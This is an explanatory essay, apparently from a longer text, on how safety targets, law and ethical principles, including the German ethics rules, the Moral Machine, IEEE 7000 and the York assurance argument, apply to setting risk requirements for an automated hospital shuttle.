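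Positive risk balance comes from the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. In 2017 it concluded that authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The commission did not specify which human drivers. Suppose average drivers on comparable roads would cause 0.0004 deaths a year over the shuttle's hours of operation.

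The hospital is also considering a second design. The shuttle would slow down at the ambulance bay, and a marshal would stand on the roadway there to hold people back. This would cut the total to 0.00015 deaths a year, but the marshal would have a yearly risk of 30 in a million.

| Criterion | Limit | Original shuttle | Slower shuttle with marshal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | HSE's bounds, and no reasonable precaution left out | Fails until it slows down at the bay | Depends on what it would cost to protect the marshal |
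| At least as good as the old system | 0.0002 deaths a year | Fails (0.0003) | Passes (0.00015) |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 10 in a million a year for each person | Passes (5) | Fails (30) |
| Positive risk balance | Fewer than 0.0004 deaths a year | Passes | Passes |

The second design halves the number of deaths but fails the German rule, which the first design passes, because the German rule limits the risk to each person while the French rule adds up deaths. Both comparative criteria also depend on what the shuttle replaces. A hospital with a badly driven old minibus could buy a less safe shuttle than a hospital whose minibus is safe. ALARP avoids this problem, and it is the only one of the four that can require further precautions in a design that already meets its numerical limit, but somebody has to think of those precautions. The hospital could reasonably combine a limit on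 individual risk, a comparison with the minibus and a search for affordable precautions. A barrier for the marshal might satisfy all three.

### Targets in other industries

Industries set very different targets, partly because they limit different things.

| Sector | Target | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 in a billion flight hours | Each type of system failure that could destroy the aircraft |
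| Rail (EU) | 1 in a billion operating hours | A technical failure that could directly kill many people |
| Road (EU, automated vehicles) | 1 in 10 million operating hours, as an indication | Deaths |
| Nuclear power (US) | 0.1 per cent of a person's risk from all other accidents | Prompt death of somebody living near the plant after a reactor accident |
| Medicine | No general figure | Regulators weigh each treatment's risks against its benefits |

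The aviation target is a hundred times lower than the road figure because it covers only one type of failure, and regulators derived it by assuming that an airliner has about a hundred such types. Together, these may cause one catastrophe in 10 million hours. If everyone on board dies, each passenger's risk from system failures is 1 in 10 million per hour, the same as for the road. But one failure in the air can kill 200 people at once. Societies tend to fear one such crash more than 200 separate deaths, so the German rule tightens its limit for systems that could kill very many people in a single accident.

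Consent explains much of the difference between the risks people accept from medicine and from nuclear power. Heart bypass surgery kills roughly 1 or 2 of every 100 patients within a month, and patients accept this because they expect to do worse without the operation. People who live near a reactor did not individually agree to its risks, and they get the same electricity as people who live far away. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts risks about a thousand times as great from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He inferred what people accept from their existing behaviour, although many may not have known the risks or had an alternative.

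Some safety targets come mainly from history. In the aviation calculation, regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. Road traffic never had a comparable target, because cars spread before anybody asked how many deaths were acceptable. For the shuttle, consent is a better guide than history. Its passengers choose to ride and benefit from the journey, whereas a patient crossing the road may do neither, so the hospital has good reason to set a stricter limit for people outside the vehicle.

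### The law on automated driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and staying within the conditions for which the vehicle was designed. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was to run until 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to a parliamentary committee, gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

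The careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Law Commissions had also considered two other standards, "safer than the average driver" and "as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault". The people they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed on how much safer.

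The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target because early deployments are too small to produce enough data, accident rates vary between types of road, and some police records are unreliable. The results would also arrive only after the vehicle was on the road. Examiners are to judge the vehicle's behaviour instead. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

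The Department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This inference works fairly well for people, because somebody who drives competently for 40 minutes in a test will almost certainly also recognise a person lying in the road. But a learned component can drive faultlessly for months and still classify that person as luggage. Behavioural tests therefore need support from the other evidence Britain plans to require, including a safety case and monitoring in service.

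In a footnote to its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission does suggest a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing such vehicles to market. Under the regulation, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The shuttle runs 4,000 hours a year, so the Commission's figure is equivalent to 0.0004 deaths a year, and both of the hospital's designs would meet it.

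Meeting the figure is not enough for approval, and manufacturers may use another measure. According to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the figure comes from aggregated European accident data and does not reflect how well careful drivers or the best technology perform. It is therefore a weaker standard than the text the footnote accompanies. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted the regulation to require criteria stricter than the recent accident record for the same service or area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left this part unchanged. It lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, but only for automated valet parking.

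The regulation's detailed tests may affect the shuttle more than the indicative death rate does. The tests for pedestrians who start to cross are based on a vehicle with standing passengers that begins to brake within a tenth of a second and can slow by 6 metres per second every second. Such a vehicle would stop from 20 km/h in about 3.5 metres and would not reach the patient who steps out five metres ahead. The hospital's shuttle needs eight metres, so it could meet the indicative death rate and still fall short of the braking assumed in the tests.

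The United Nations adopted worldwide rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case, operate an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. The draft rules did not prescribe a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The general standard is a competent and careful human driver. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, whether by modelling a reference driver or by assessing behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard in different ways.

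The date the rules take effect is less certain. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gave a date about a month after adoption, whereas the Department for Transport expected early 2027. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect only after countries have had six months to object, so the later date is more likely for the binding regulation. Small shuttles may also get their own rules, since UN expert groups concluded that these vehicles might need a separate category, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

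### Better than the average human

Supporters of automated driving often argue that any machine safer than the average human driver should be on the road. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The machine would cause fewer deaths per kilometre than the average human driver.
2. Each kilometre it drives would replace a kilometre of human driving.
3. Society should choose the option with fewer deaths, whoever the victims are.
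4. Society should therefore allow the machine on the road.

Premise 1 depends on which humans make up the average. Suppose sober, attentive people do 95 per cent of the driving and cause 1 death per unit of distance, while drunk or distracted people do the other 5 per cent and cause 10. The average is 1.45. A machine that causes 1.2 deaths is 17 per cent safer than the average driver but 20 per cent more dangerous than a sober, attentive one, so whether it saves lives depends on which drivers it replaces. The hospital's minibus driver is presumably sober, so the national average is the wrong comparison for the shuttle. The safety charity RoSPA warns that aggregate comparisons can mask such differences. The British draft partly addresses this by requiring comparisons with unimpaired, attentive drivers in similar places, though an average can still hide a rising risk to wheelchair users.

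The machine's own safety figure is also uncertain. Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers takes billions of miles of driving, so before deployment nobody can distinguish a machine that is 10 per cent safer from one that is 10 per cent more dangerous. Uncertainty alone does not defeat the argument. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the machine halves deaths and a 20 per cent chance that it doubles them, the expected result is still a 20 per cent fall. But the 80 per cent is somebody's judgement, often the manufacturer's. A bad outcome would also affect every copy at once, so it is important to start with a small fleet that can be withdrawn.

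Premise 2 often fails. A cheap robotaxi may replace bus journeys, which are safer than car journeys, or lead people to make extra trips. The shuttle might replace walking, which would spare some patients a fall in the dark but add a vehicle to the roads.

The moral difficulty is in premise 3. In the hospital's second design, the marshal would face a new danger so that others would be safer. If automation lowered everybody's risk, there would be little to object to, even though different people would eventually die, because each person would have had good reason to agree in advance. If it lowers most people's risk by raising somebody else's, the people put at greater risk do not have that reason, even if the total risk falls. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for risks that fall on everyone alike and doubtful for risks that move from one group to another.

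### The cost of waiting

Keeping automated vehicles off the road also leads to deaths if they are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. Suppose automated vehicles take over driving that now accounts for a tenth of those deaths, or 4,000 a year. They start out 10 per cent safer than the drivers they replace and improve steadily to 90 per cent safer over ten years. On average, they would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, or 20,000 over the decade. A government that waits until the vehicles are 90 per cent safer would save none of those people. It may also wait much longer than ten years, because developers use experience on real roads to improve the vehicles.

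In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing automated vehicles once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early introduction saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions they modelled, and over several decades the difference sometimes exceeded half a million lives. Officials have an incentive to be too cautious even when caution kills more people, because they would have to publicly explain approving a vehicle that killed a child, but nobody holds them responsible for the unidentified people who die during a delay. The Department for Transport says it does not demand more than careful and competent driving because a higher standard would probably delay the benefits.

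This argument is strong once there is good evidence that a vehicle is safer, and Waymo's injury record suggests that it can apply to real fleets. It is a weaker case for deploying the next company's vehicle, because the model assumes the 10 per cent improvement, which nobody can measure in advance. The model also assumes that experience on the road makes the vehicles better, but early deployment can instead set the technology back. After the 2023 crash in San Francisco, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the company's robotaxis.

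Phil Koopman argues that a better average safety record is not enough. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work with the law professor William Widen, he says an acceptable vehicle must meet several conditions at once. It must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, and its maker must fix known defects even if the fleet's overall record is good. A human driver who runs a red light and kills somebody cannot use 20 years of safe driving as an excuse, and Koopman sees no reason to allow a manufacturer that excuse. He also objects to a company justifying deaths now by promising to save lives later, because it may not save them.

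A supporter of early deployment could reply that a court can make a manufacturer pay for negligent driving without removing a fleet that saves lives. That answers the point about red lights reasonably well, but not the one about promises, because if a fleet proves more dangerous than expected, compensation will not save the lives it was supposed to save. Koopman's conditions are best understood as limits on how a company may deploy, and a company that meets them can still start before its fleet is perfect.

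### What the public demands

Surveys suggest that people want machines to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in China and concluded that the public would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In the United States, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that one reason for such demands is that most people think they drive better than average, so a machine that is merely safer than average seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Many of them must be wrong about their own driving, but the sober drivers in the example above would be right.

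In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explored the "careful and competent" standard in workshops. Participants gave it moderate support, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the standard of average driving. They found the phrase ambiguous and tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. The JRC's guidance allows manufacturers to account for society's lower tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles than of crashes by ordinary ones.

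Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would accept after using a vehicle for a year, and people do not always base their answers on the risks they would face. The answers still matter to the hospital, because patients who distrust the shuttle will not ride in it. If patients demand that the shuttle be four times as safe as the minibus, it may cause at most 0.00005 deaths a year, and the design with the marshal would cause three times that many. Keeping the minibus instead of adopting that design would mean 0.00005 more deaths a year, or one more in 20,000 years. For one campus, this is a small added risk to accept for the sake of trust. If a country applied the same fourfold demand to all its traffic, thousands more people could die.

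## Turning differing ethical standards into requirements

A limit on total deaths does not determine who bears the remaining risk. The hospital could leave that decision to its engineers, on the grounds that safety requirements don't favour any particular ethical values. People who disagree about ethics still agree that the shuttle should not run into patients, and its stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the road.

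This view is partly right. Whether a specification meets a requirement is a matter of logic and physics, but somebody has to choose the requirement. Dobbe (2022) observes in *A System Safety Perspective for Developing and Governing Artificial Intelligence* that safety is "understood, formalized and experienced differently by different people", and therefore wants the people exposed to a hazard to have a voice in preventing it. Some definitions of safety are still better than others, and a manager who counted only damage to the shuttle would be wrong. But several definitions are defensible, and they lead to different shuttle designs.

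### Where values enter the specification

The shuttle could break a patient's hip, which everybody counts as harm, but it could also make a patient late for chemotherapy or frighten somebody with dementia into staying indoors. An analyst who leaves out such effects is making a value judgement. Dobbe describes how Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an automated risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe argues that the system's model should have included what a false accusation does to a family. The designers could then have treated false accusations as a hazard and set constraints to prevent them.

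A specification also determines whose risk counts. If the engineers test the system only with people who use the marked crossings, visitors who take a short cut get less protection, whether or not anybody thinks they deserve less. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk when its car killed Elaine Herzberg.

Then somebody has to weigh missed people against needless stops. Let p be the probability that an unclear object ahead is a person, M the average harm from hitting a person, and N the average harm from a needless stop. The expected harm is pM if the shuttle drives on and (1 − p)N if it brakes, assuming that braking prevents the collision. The shuttle should therefore brake when

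p > N / (N + M)

On the earlier figures, 1 collision in 10 and 1 needless stop in 10,000 cause a serious injury, so M is 0.1, N is 0.0001, and the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. This threshold gives passengers and pedestrians equal weight. If an injured pedestrian counts double, the threshold halves. If the hospital keeps equal weights but also counts the delay and discomfort of each needless stop, valuing them at a thousandth of a serious injury, N rises to 0.0011 and the threshold to about 1.1 per cent. The shuttle would then drive on towards an object that had a 1 in 100 chance of being a person.

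Whoever approves these numbers accepts a risk on behalf of porters, children and unconscious patients. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, points out that choosing a speed means trading road users' physical wellbeing against their mobility. It proposes risk acceptance criteria that can differ between stakeholders. A patient who cannot walk may prefer a higher shuttle speed than a porter who crosses the route all day, and braking tests cannot show which of them is right.

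### Two thresholds with the same total

Suppose the supplier offers two settings. The cautious setting brakes for almost anything, which makes some passengers fall. The smooth setting needs stronger evidence before it brakes, so it misses more people on the road, especially children, who are small and often half hidden. Each setting causes 30 serious injuries in 10,000 years. The campus has 2,000 regular passengers, and 1,000 adults and 200 children from the staff nursery regularly cross the route on foot. All the figures are invented and, for simplicity, nobody belongs to two groups.

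| Group | Injuries in 10,000 years, cautious | Yearly risk per person, cautious | Injuries in 10,000 years, smooth | Yearly risk per person, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 20 | 1.0 in a million | 8 | 0.4 in a million |
| Adults on foot | 8 | 0.8 in a million | 12 | 1.2 in a million |
| Children on foot | 2 | 1.0 in a million | 10 | 5.0 in a million |
| Total | 30 | | 30 | |

Somebody who wants only to minimise the number of injuries has no reason to prefer either setting. But somebody who wants to minimise the healthy years lost would prefer the cautious one, because a child may live with a disability for 70 years and an elderly passenger for eight.

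Equal protection also favours the cautious setting, under which everybody's risk is nearly the same. But if equality were the only rule, raising everybody's risk to 5 in a million would satisfy it perfectly, and adding a sensor that protected only adults would count as a change for the worse. Equality makes more sense alongside a limit on the risk itself.

Priority to the worst off avoids that problem, because it depends on how the person in the worst position fares. If that is the person at greatest risk from the shuttle, the cautious setting is better, since its highest risk is 1 in a million rather than 5 in a million. But if it is the person in the worst health, that may be a frail passenger, who is safer under the smooth setting.

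Consent is also a reason to choose the cautious setting, because passengers choose to board, while nursery children cannot agree to a risk. This argument is weaker for a patient who has little choice about boarding because she cannot walk to the clinic.

An intermediate setting that injured 12 passengers, 10 adults on foot and 6 children, or 28 people in all, would make these principles conflict more sharply. To minimise injuries, the hospital would now choose this setting, although each child's risk is 3 in a million. Under equal protection, it would still choose the cautious one. Accepting two extra injuries in 10,000 years to cut each child's risk by two-thirds seems reasonable, but accepting 20 might not be. The hospital could also fit seat belts, which would make the cautious setting less dangerous for passengers and might remove the conflict.

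### Whom detectors miss

Measurements partly support the children's higher risk in this example. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in which annotators had labelled people's apparent age and gender. On average, the detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps were much smaller for gender (1.19 points) and skin tone (0.44 points), though the skin-tone labels came from a single American dataset. At night, the detectors missed women more often than men. Detectors were sometimes both fairer and more accurate in brighter scenes, so better street lighting might help everyone on the campus.

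More recently, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors for differences by posture instead of age or gender, using images of about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, had their arms straight, or were seen from the side. The side view matters most for safety because it is usually the view of somebody crossing the road. Hiding a person's lower body also reduced detection more than hiding the head, so detectors may struggle with a patient who has a blanket over her legs.

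Changing a detection threshold can also redistribute risk. In their tests, raising the confidence that the most accurate detector required for a detection from 0 to 0.75 increased the overall miss rate from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent. The gap in miss rates between people with a hidden right knee and people with a visible one grew from 1.6 to 12.6 percentage points. So an engineer who raises the threshold to make the ride smoother may put most of the added risk on people who were already hard to detect.

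Both studies tested research detectors on single camera images, so they measured neither injury rates nor the performance of the shuttle's lidar. Their results still justify a separate requirement for each group, because an average can hide a large difference. Suppose the shuttle's guard may miss at most 1 person in 250. If children make up 5 per cent of the people who cross, the guard could miss 1 child in 25 and still meet the limit, provided it missed only about 1 adult in 475. A limit for each group would prevent this, but the hospital would need 750 failure-free crossings for every group instead of 750 altogether.

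### The Moral Machine

Some people would let the public decide how to share the risk. The largest attempt to find out what the public thinks is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Players of its online game chose who should die when a driverless car could not avoid killing somebody, for example an elderly pedestrian or a child. Each session had 13 choices, and the scenarios varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

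Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Their answers placed 130 countries in three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan, than in a "Western" one, and was strongest in a "Southern" cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

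The popularity of a preference does not make it a moral rule. Players also tended to spare people of higher social status, and a manufacturer who followed that preference would put homeless people at greater risk. Awad and colleagues did not claim that policymakers must obey the results, and they acknowledged that their self-selected players did not represent whole populations. The format of the game also affected the answers. Most people chose to treat the potential victims equally when Bigman and Gray (2020) gave them that option.

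Another objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. With a patient five metres ahead, the shuttle has about a second, cannot tell a doctor from a burglar, and should brake. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), argues that everyday situations raise more important questions, such as how fast to approach a crossing with a poor view. Three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, have replied that the dilemmas still arise statistically. Over millions of journeys, a car that keeps slightly further from lorries and closer to cyclists will shift risk onto the cyclists.

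They are right about that, and the shuttle's two thresholds are an example. But the reply also makes the experiment a weaker guide, because players chose between deaths that were certain. Someone who would save a child over an elderly woman in the game may still think both should face the same small risk on the way to the clinic.

### The German rules

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving reached a very different position in June 2017. Its 14 experts, led by a former constitutional judge, issued 20 rules. One puts human life above animals and property, as most players in the game did. Another forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable, so a manufacturer may not act on the players' preference for the young.

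The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The members could not fully agree on how to reconcile these two statements. The rule also forbids people who help create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who do not.

That last part gives the hospital a reason to reject the smooth setting, which makes passengers safer by putting children on foot at greater risk. The ban on distinguishing by age is harder to apply. The smooth setting contains no instruction about children, who are worse off only because the detector misses them more often. The commission was thinking of deliberate choices in emergencies, so its wording may not cover this case. For the same reason, the ban should not stop the hospital from slowing the shuttle outside the nursery, where nobody is in danger yet.

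Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving shows that an ethical rule can become a binding requirement. A vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and, if it cannot avoid endangering somebody, must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The ban is aimed mainly at instructions to weigh people this way, which engineers can check for fairly easily. Showing that a learned detector protects everybody equally takes much more work.

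### From values to requirements

Several methods exist for getting from a principle to something an engineer can test. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), proposes a hierarchy with three levels. At the top are values, in the middle are norms that say what a value demands in this setting, and at the bottom are design requirements. For the shuttle, one branch might be:

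- Value: fairness between people on the campus.
- Norm: a child on the road should be no less safe from the shuttle than an adult.
- Requirements: the guard misses at most 1 child in 250, and the shuttle keeps to 10 km/h beside the nursery.

Each item makes the one above it more specific and exists for its sake. A reviewer can read upwards to find requirements that serve no value, and downwards to check whether meeting the requirements would satisfy the norm. Meeting the two requirements here might not be enough to satisfy it, for instance if children usually step out closer to the shuttle than adults do.

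The hierarchy makes a conflict between values visible but doesn't resolve it. In later work, van de Poel discusses several ways to deal with such a conflict, including weighing the values on one scale, setting a minimum for each, reconsidering what a value demands, or inventing an option that serves both. His example of the last is the storm barrier in the Eastern Scheldt, a Dutch estuary. A solid dam would have protected people from floods but destroyed the saltwater habitat and the shellfish trade, so engineers built gates that close only in storms. They did this long before anybody drew a value hierarchy for the barrier, so the example is evidence that value conflicts can have technical solutions, but not that using a hierarchy produces them.

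IEEE 7000, a standard that an international engineering association published in 2021, is a process for a whole development team:

1. The team describes where and how people will use the system, and identifies everyone it affects.
2. With those people, the team asks what benefits and harms would follow, how widespread use would affect people's character, and which duties are at stake. The three questions come from utilitarian, virtue and duty ethics.
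3. The team ranks the resulting values, obtains the agreement of senior managers and records the result in a value register.
4. It turns the values into ethical requirements, and these into requirements for the system.
5. It assesses the risk that the design will violate them and chooses controls.

The ranking determines what happens in a conflict, but the standard does not specify the ranking. Two hospitals could follow every step of the standard and still choose opposite thresholds. An auditor could confirm that each hospital had consulted its patients, but not that either had chosen well.

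In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann tested the questions from step 2. Participants who applied the three ethical theories to planned products came up with a wide range of values. This supports the claim that the questions broaden a team's view, but the study covered product ideas rather than finished designs, so it does not show whether the team then builds anything different. Spiekermann had also helped lead work on the standard.

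### The York argument

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues at the University of York adapt the assurance case to ethics. They start from four principles of medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect human autonomy and be just. Transparency supports all four. The top claim is that nobody affected could reasonably object to the system's use in its intended setting. An objection is not reasonable if the objector merely wants an advantage over others.

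To support this claim, a team works through five steps:

1. List the benefits for each group, with their likelihood and importance.
2. List the remaining risks for each group in the same way.
3. List the ways the system limits people's control over their lives, for example by misleading them or leaving them unable to stop it.
4. Remove unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for little benefit must receive more benefit or compensation. Nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. The team must also check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.
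5. Bring the affected groups or their representatives together to compare their judgements about the case with general principles and practical facts, and to propose changes until everybody can accept the result. This procedure, which the team takes from the philosopher John Rawls, is called reflective equilibrium.

For the shuttle, step 4 shows that the nursery children bear only risk, because they never ride, which isn't apparent from the injury total. The hospital would have to move the route or give the children some benefit, such as a safer crossing than they had before the shuttle. If it could do neither, Porter and colleagues would judge the deployment unacceptable.

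*Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) compares three fleets of autonomous electric vehicles that could replace 50 diesel buses in an imaginary city. Fleet A has 500 light vehicles with two or four seats, Fleet B has 250 light vehicles and 25 buses, and Fleet C has 175 eight-seat shuttles. The paper ranks Fleet C safest, partly because a shuttle has room for crumple zones and emergency braking. Its carbon footprint is about the same as Fleet A's and roughly half of Fleet B's. But somebody travelling alone at night might have to share a shuttle with strangers, disabled people would have less freedom than with a car of their own, and the bus drivers would lose their jobs.

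No fleet is best for everybody, so they look for changes to Fleet C. The city could add some small vehicles for people travelling alone, let disabled drivers keep bringing their cars into the centre, and retrain the bus drivers. Only the first alters the fleet; the others are changes to policy and staffing, which an engineer working alone could not have made. The example does not show real residents reaching agreement, and McDermid and colleagues say that the best way to represent such a process in the argument remains to be seen.

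*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Dora, an automated voice system that phones British patients after cataract surgery and decides whether they need to speak to a clinician. In four workshops, the researchers found risks that had received little attention. Clinicians might take the blame for a system they had not chosen, and trainees might lose practice in routine calls. Patients who speak little English might get worse care, although they could also benefit if the system freed clinicians' time. The proposed changes included letting patients choose a human caller and setting clearer rules on responsibility.

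These results were interim. The participants were the paper's authors, half of whom worked for Dora's developer, and patients and other clinicians were to join later. Kaas and colleagues report no change to Dora as a result of the workshops. The trial therefore supports the York argument as a way to find neglected risks, but not yet as a way to change designs. The procedure also leaves open what happens if people fail to agree. Suppose the nursery's parents reject any extra risk and the patients' representative rejects a slower shuttle. Somebody still has to decide which objection is reasonable, and that person needs a legitimate mandate as well as a good method.

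### One shuttle in several countries

The shuttle's supplier may want to sell to hospitals in several countries with different laws and public attitudes. If it applies the strictest standard everywhere, it has only one product to test and protects everybody equally. But hospitals in more permissive countries would be offered a slower or more expensive shuttle, and some may keep a more dangerous minibus instead.

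Sometimes no single standard is the strictest. If one country demands harder braking to protect pedestrians and another demands gentler braking to protect standing passengers, one setting may not satisfy both. Refrigerator makers faced such a conflict in the 1990s, when they had to replace coolants that damaged the ozone layer. German makers switched to isobutane, which is flammable but hardly warms the climate. American regulators, concerned about fire, did not approve it for household refrigerators until 2011.

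Separate versions can fit each country's rules, but every version needs its own safety case, and experience with one is weaker evidence about the others. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 representative trips without a failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 trips for a single version. If three versions share those trips equally, the limit for each rises to about 1 in 3,300.

A separate version may also be cheaper and more dangerous. In 2016, safety organisations crashed a Nissan Tsuru, then on sale in Mexico, into a Nissan Versa from the American market. The results indicated that the Tsuru's driver would probably have died and the Versa's driver would have survived. The Tsuru was legal, and one argument for selling such a cheap car is that it may be safer than the motorcycle a family would otherwise buy. This argument is weaker for pedestrians, who don't save money when someone else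 buys a cheaper car.

The remaining option is a fixed minimum with local settings. The supplier guarantees certain protections everywhere and lets each hospital adjust the rest. The main drawback is the number of configurations. Three settings with three options each make 27 combinations. If each combination needs 600 failure-free crossings, the supplier has to stage 16,200. The supplier may be able to reuse tests of the brakes and cables, but may have to repeat tests of the whole guard for each combination because speed and threshold interact. A technician could also install the wrong combination.

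A few tested packages would keep most of the advantage. Testing four packages would take 2,400 crossings, and the software could refuse any other combination. The supplier would have to make the minimum strict enough to matter, for example by limiting the risk to each group and banning the use of personal characteristics in an emergency. A hospital could then still choose a package with a lower speed to give its passengers a gentler ride, but it could not choose one that detects fewer children.
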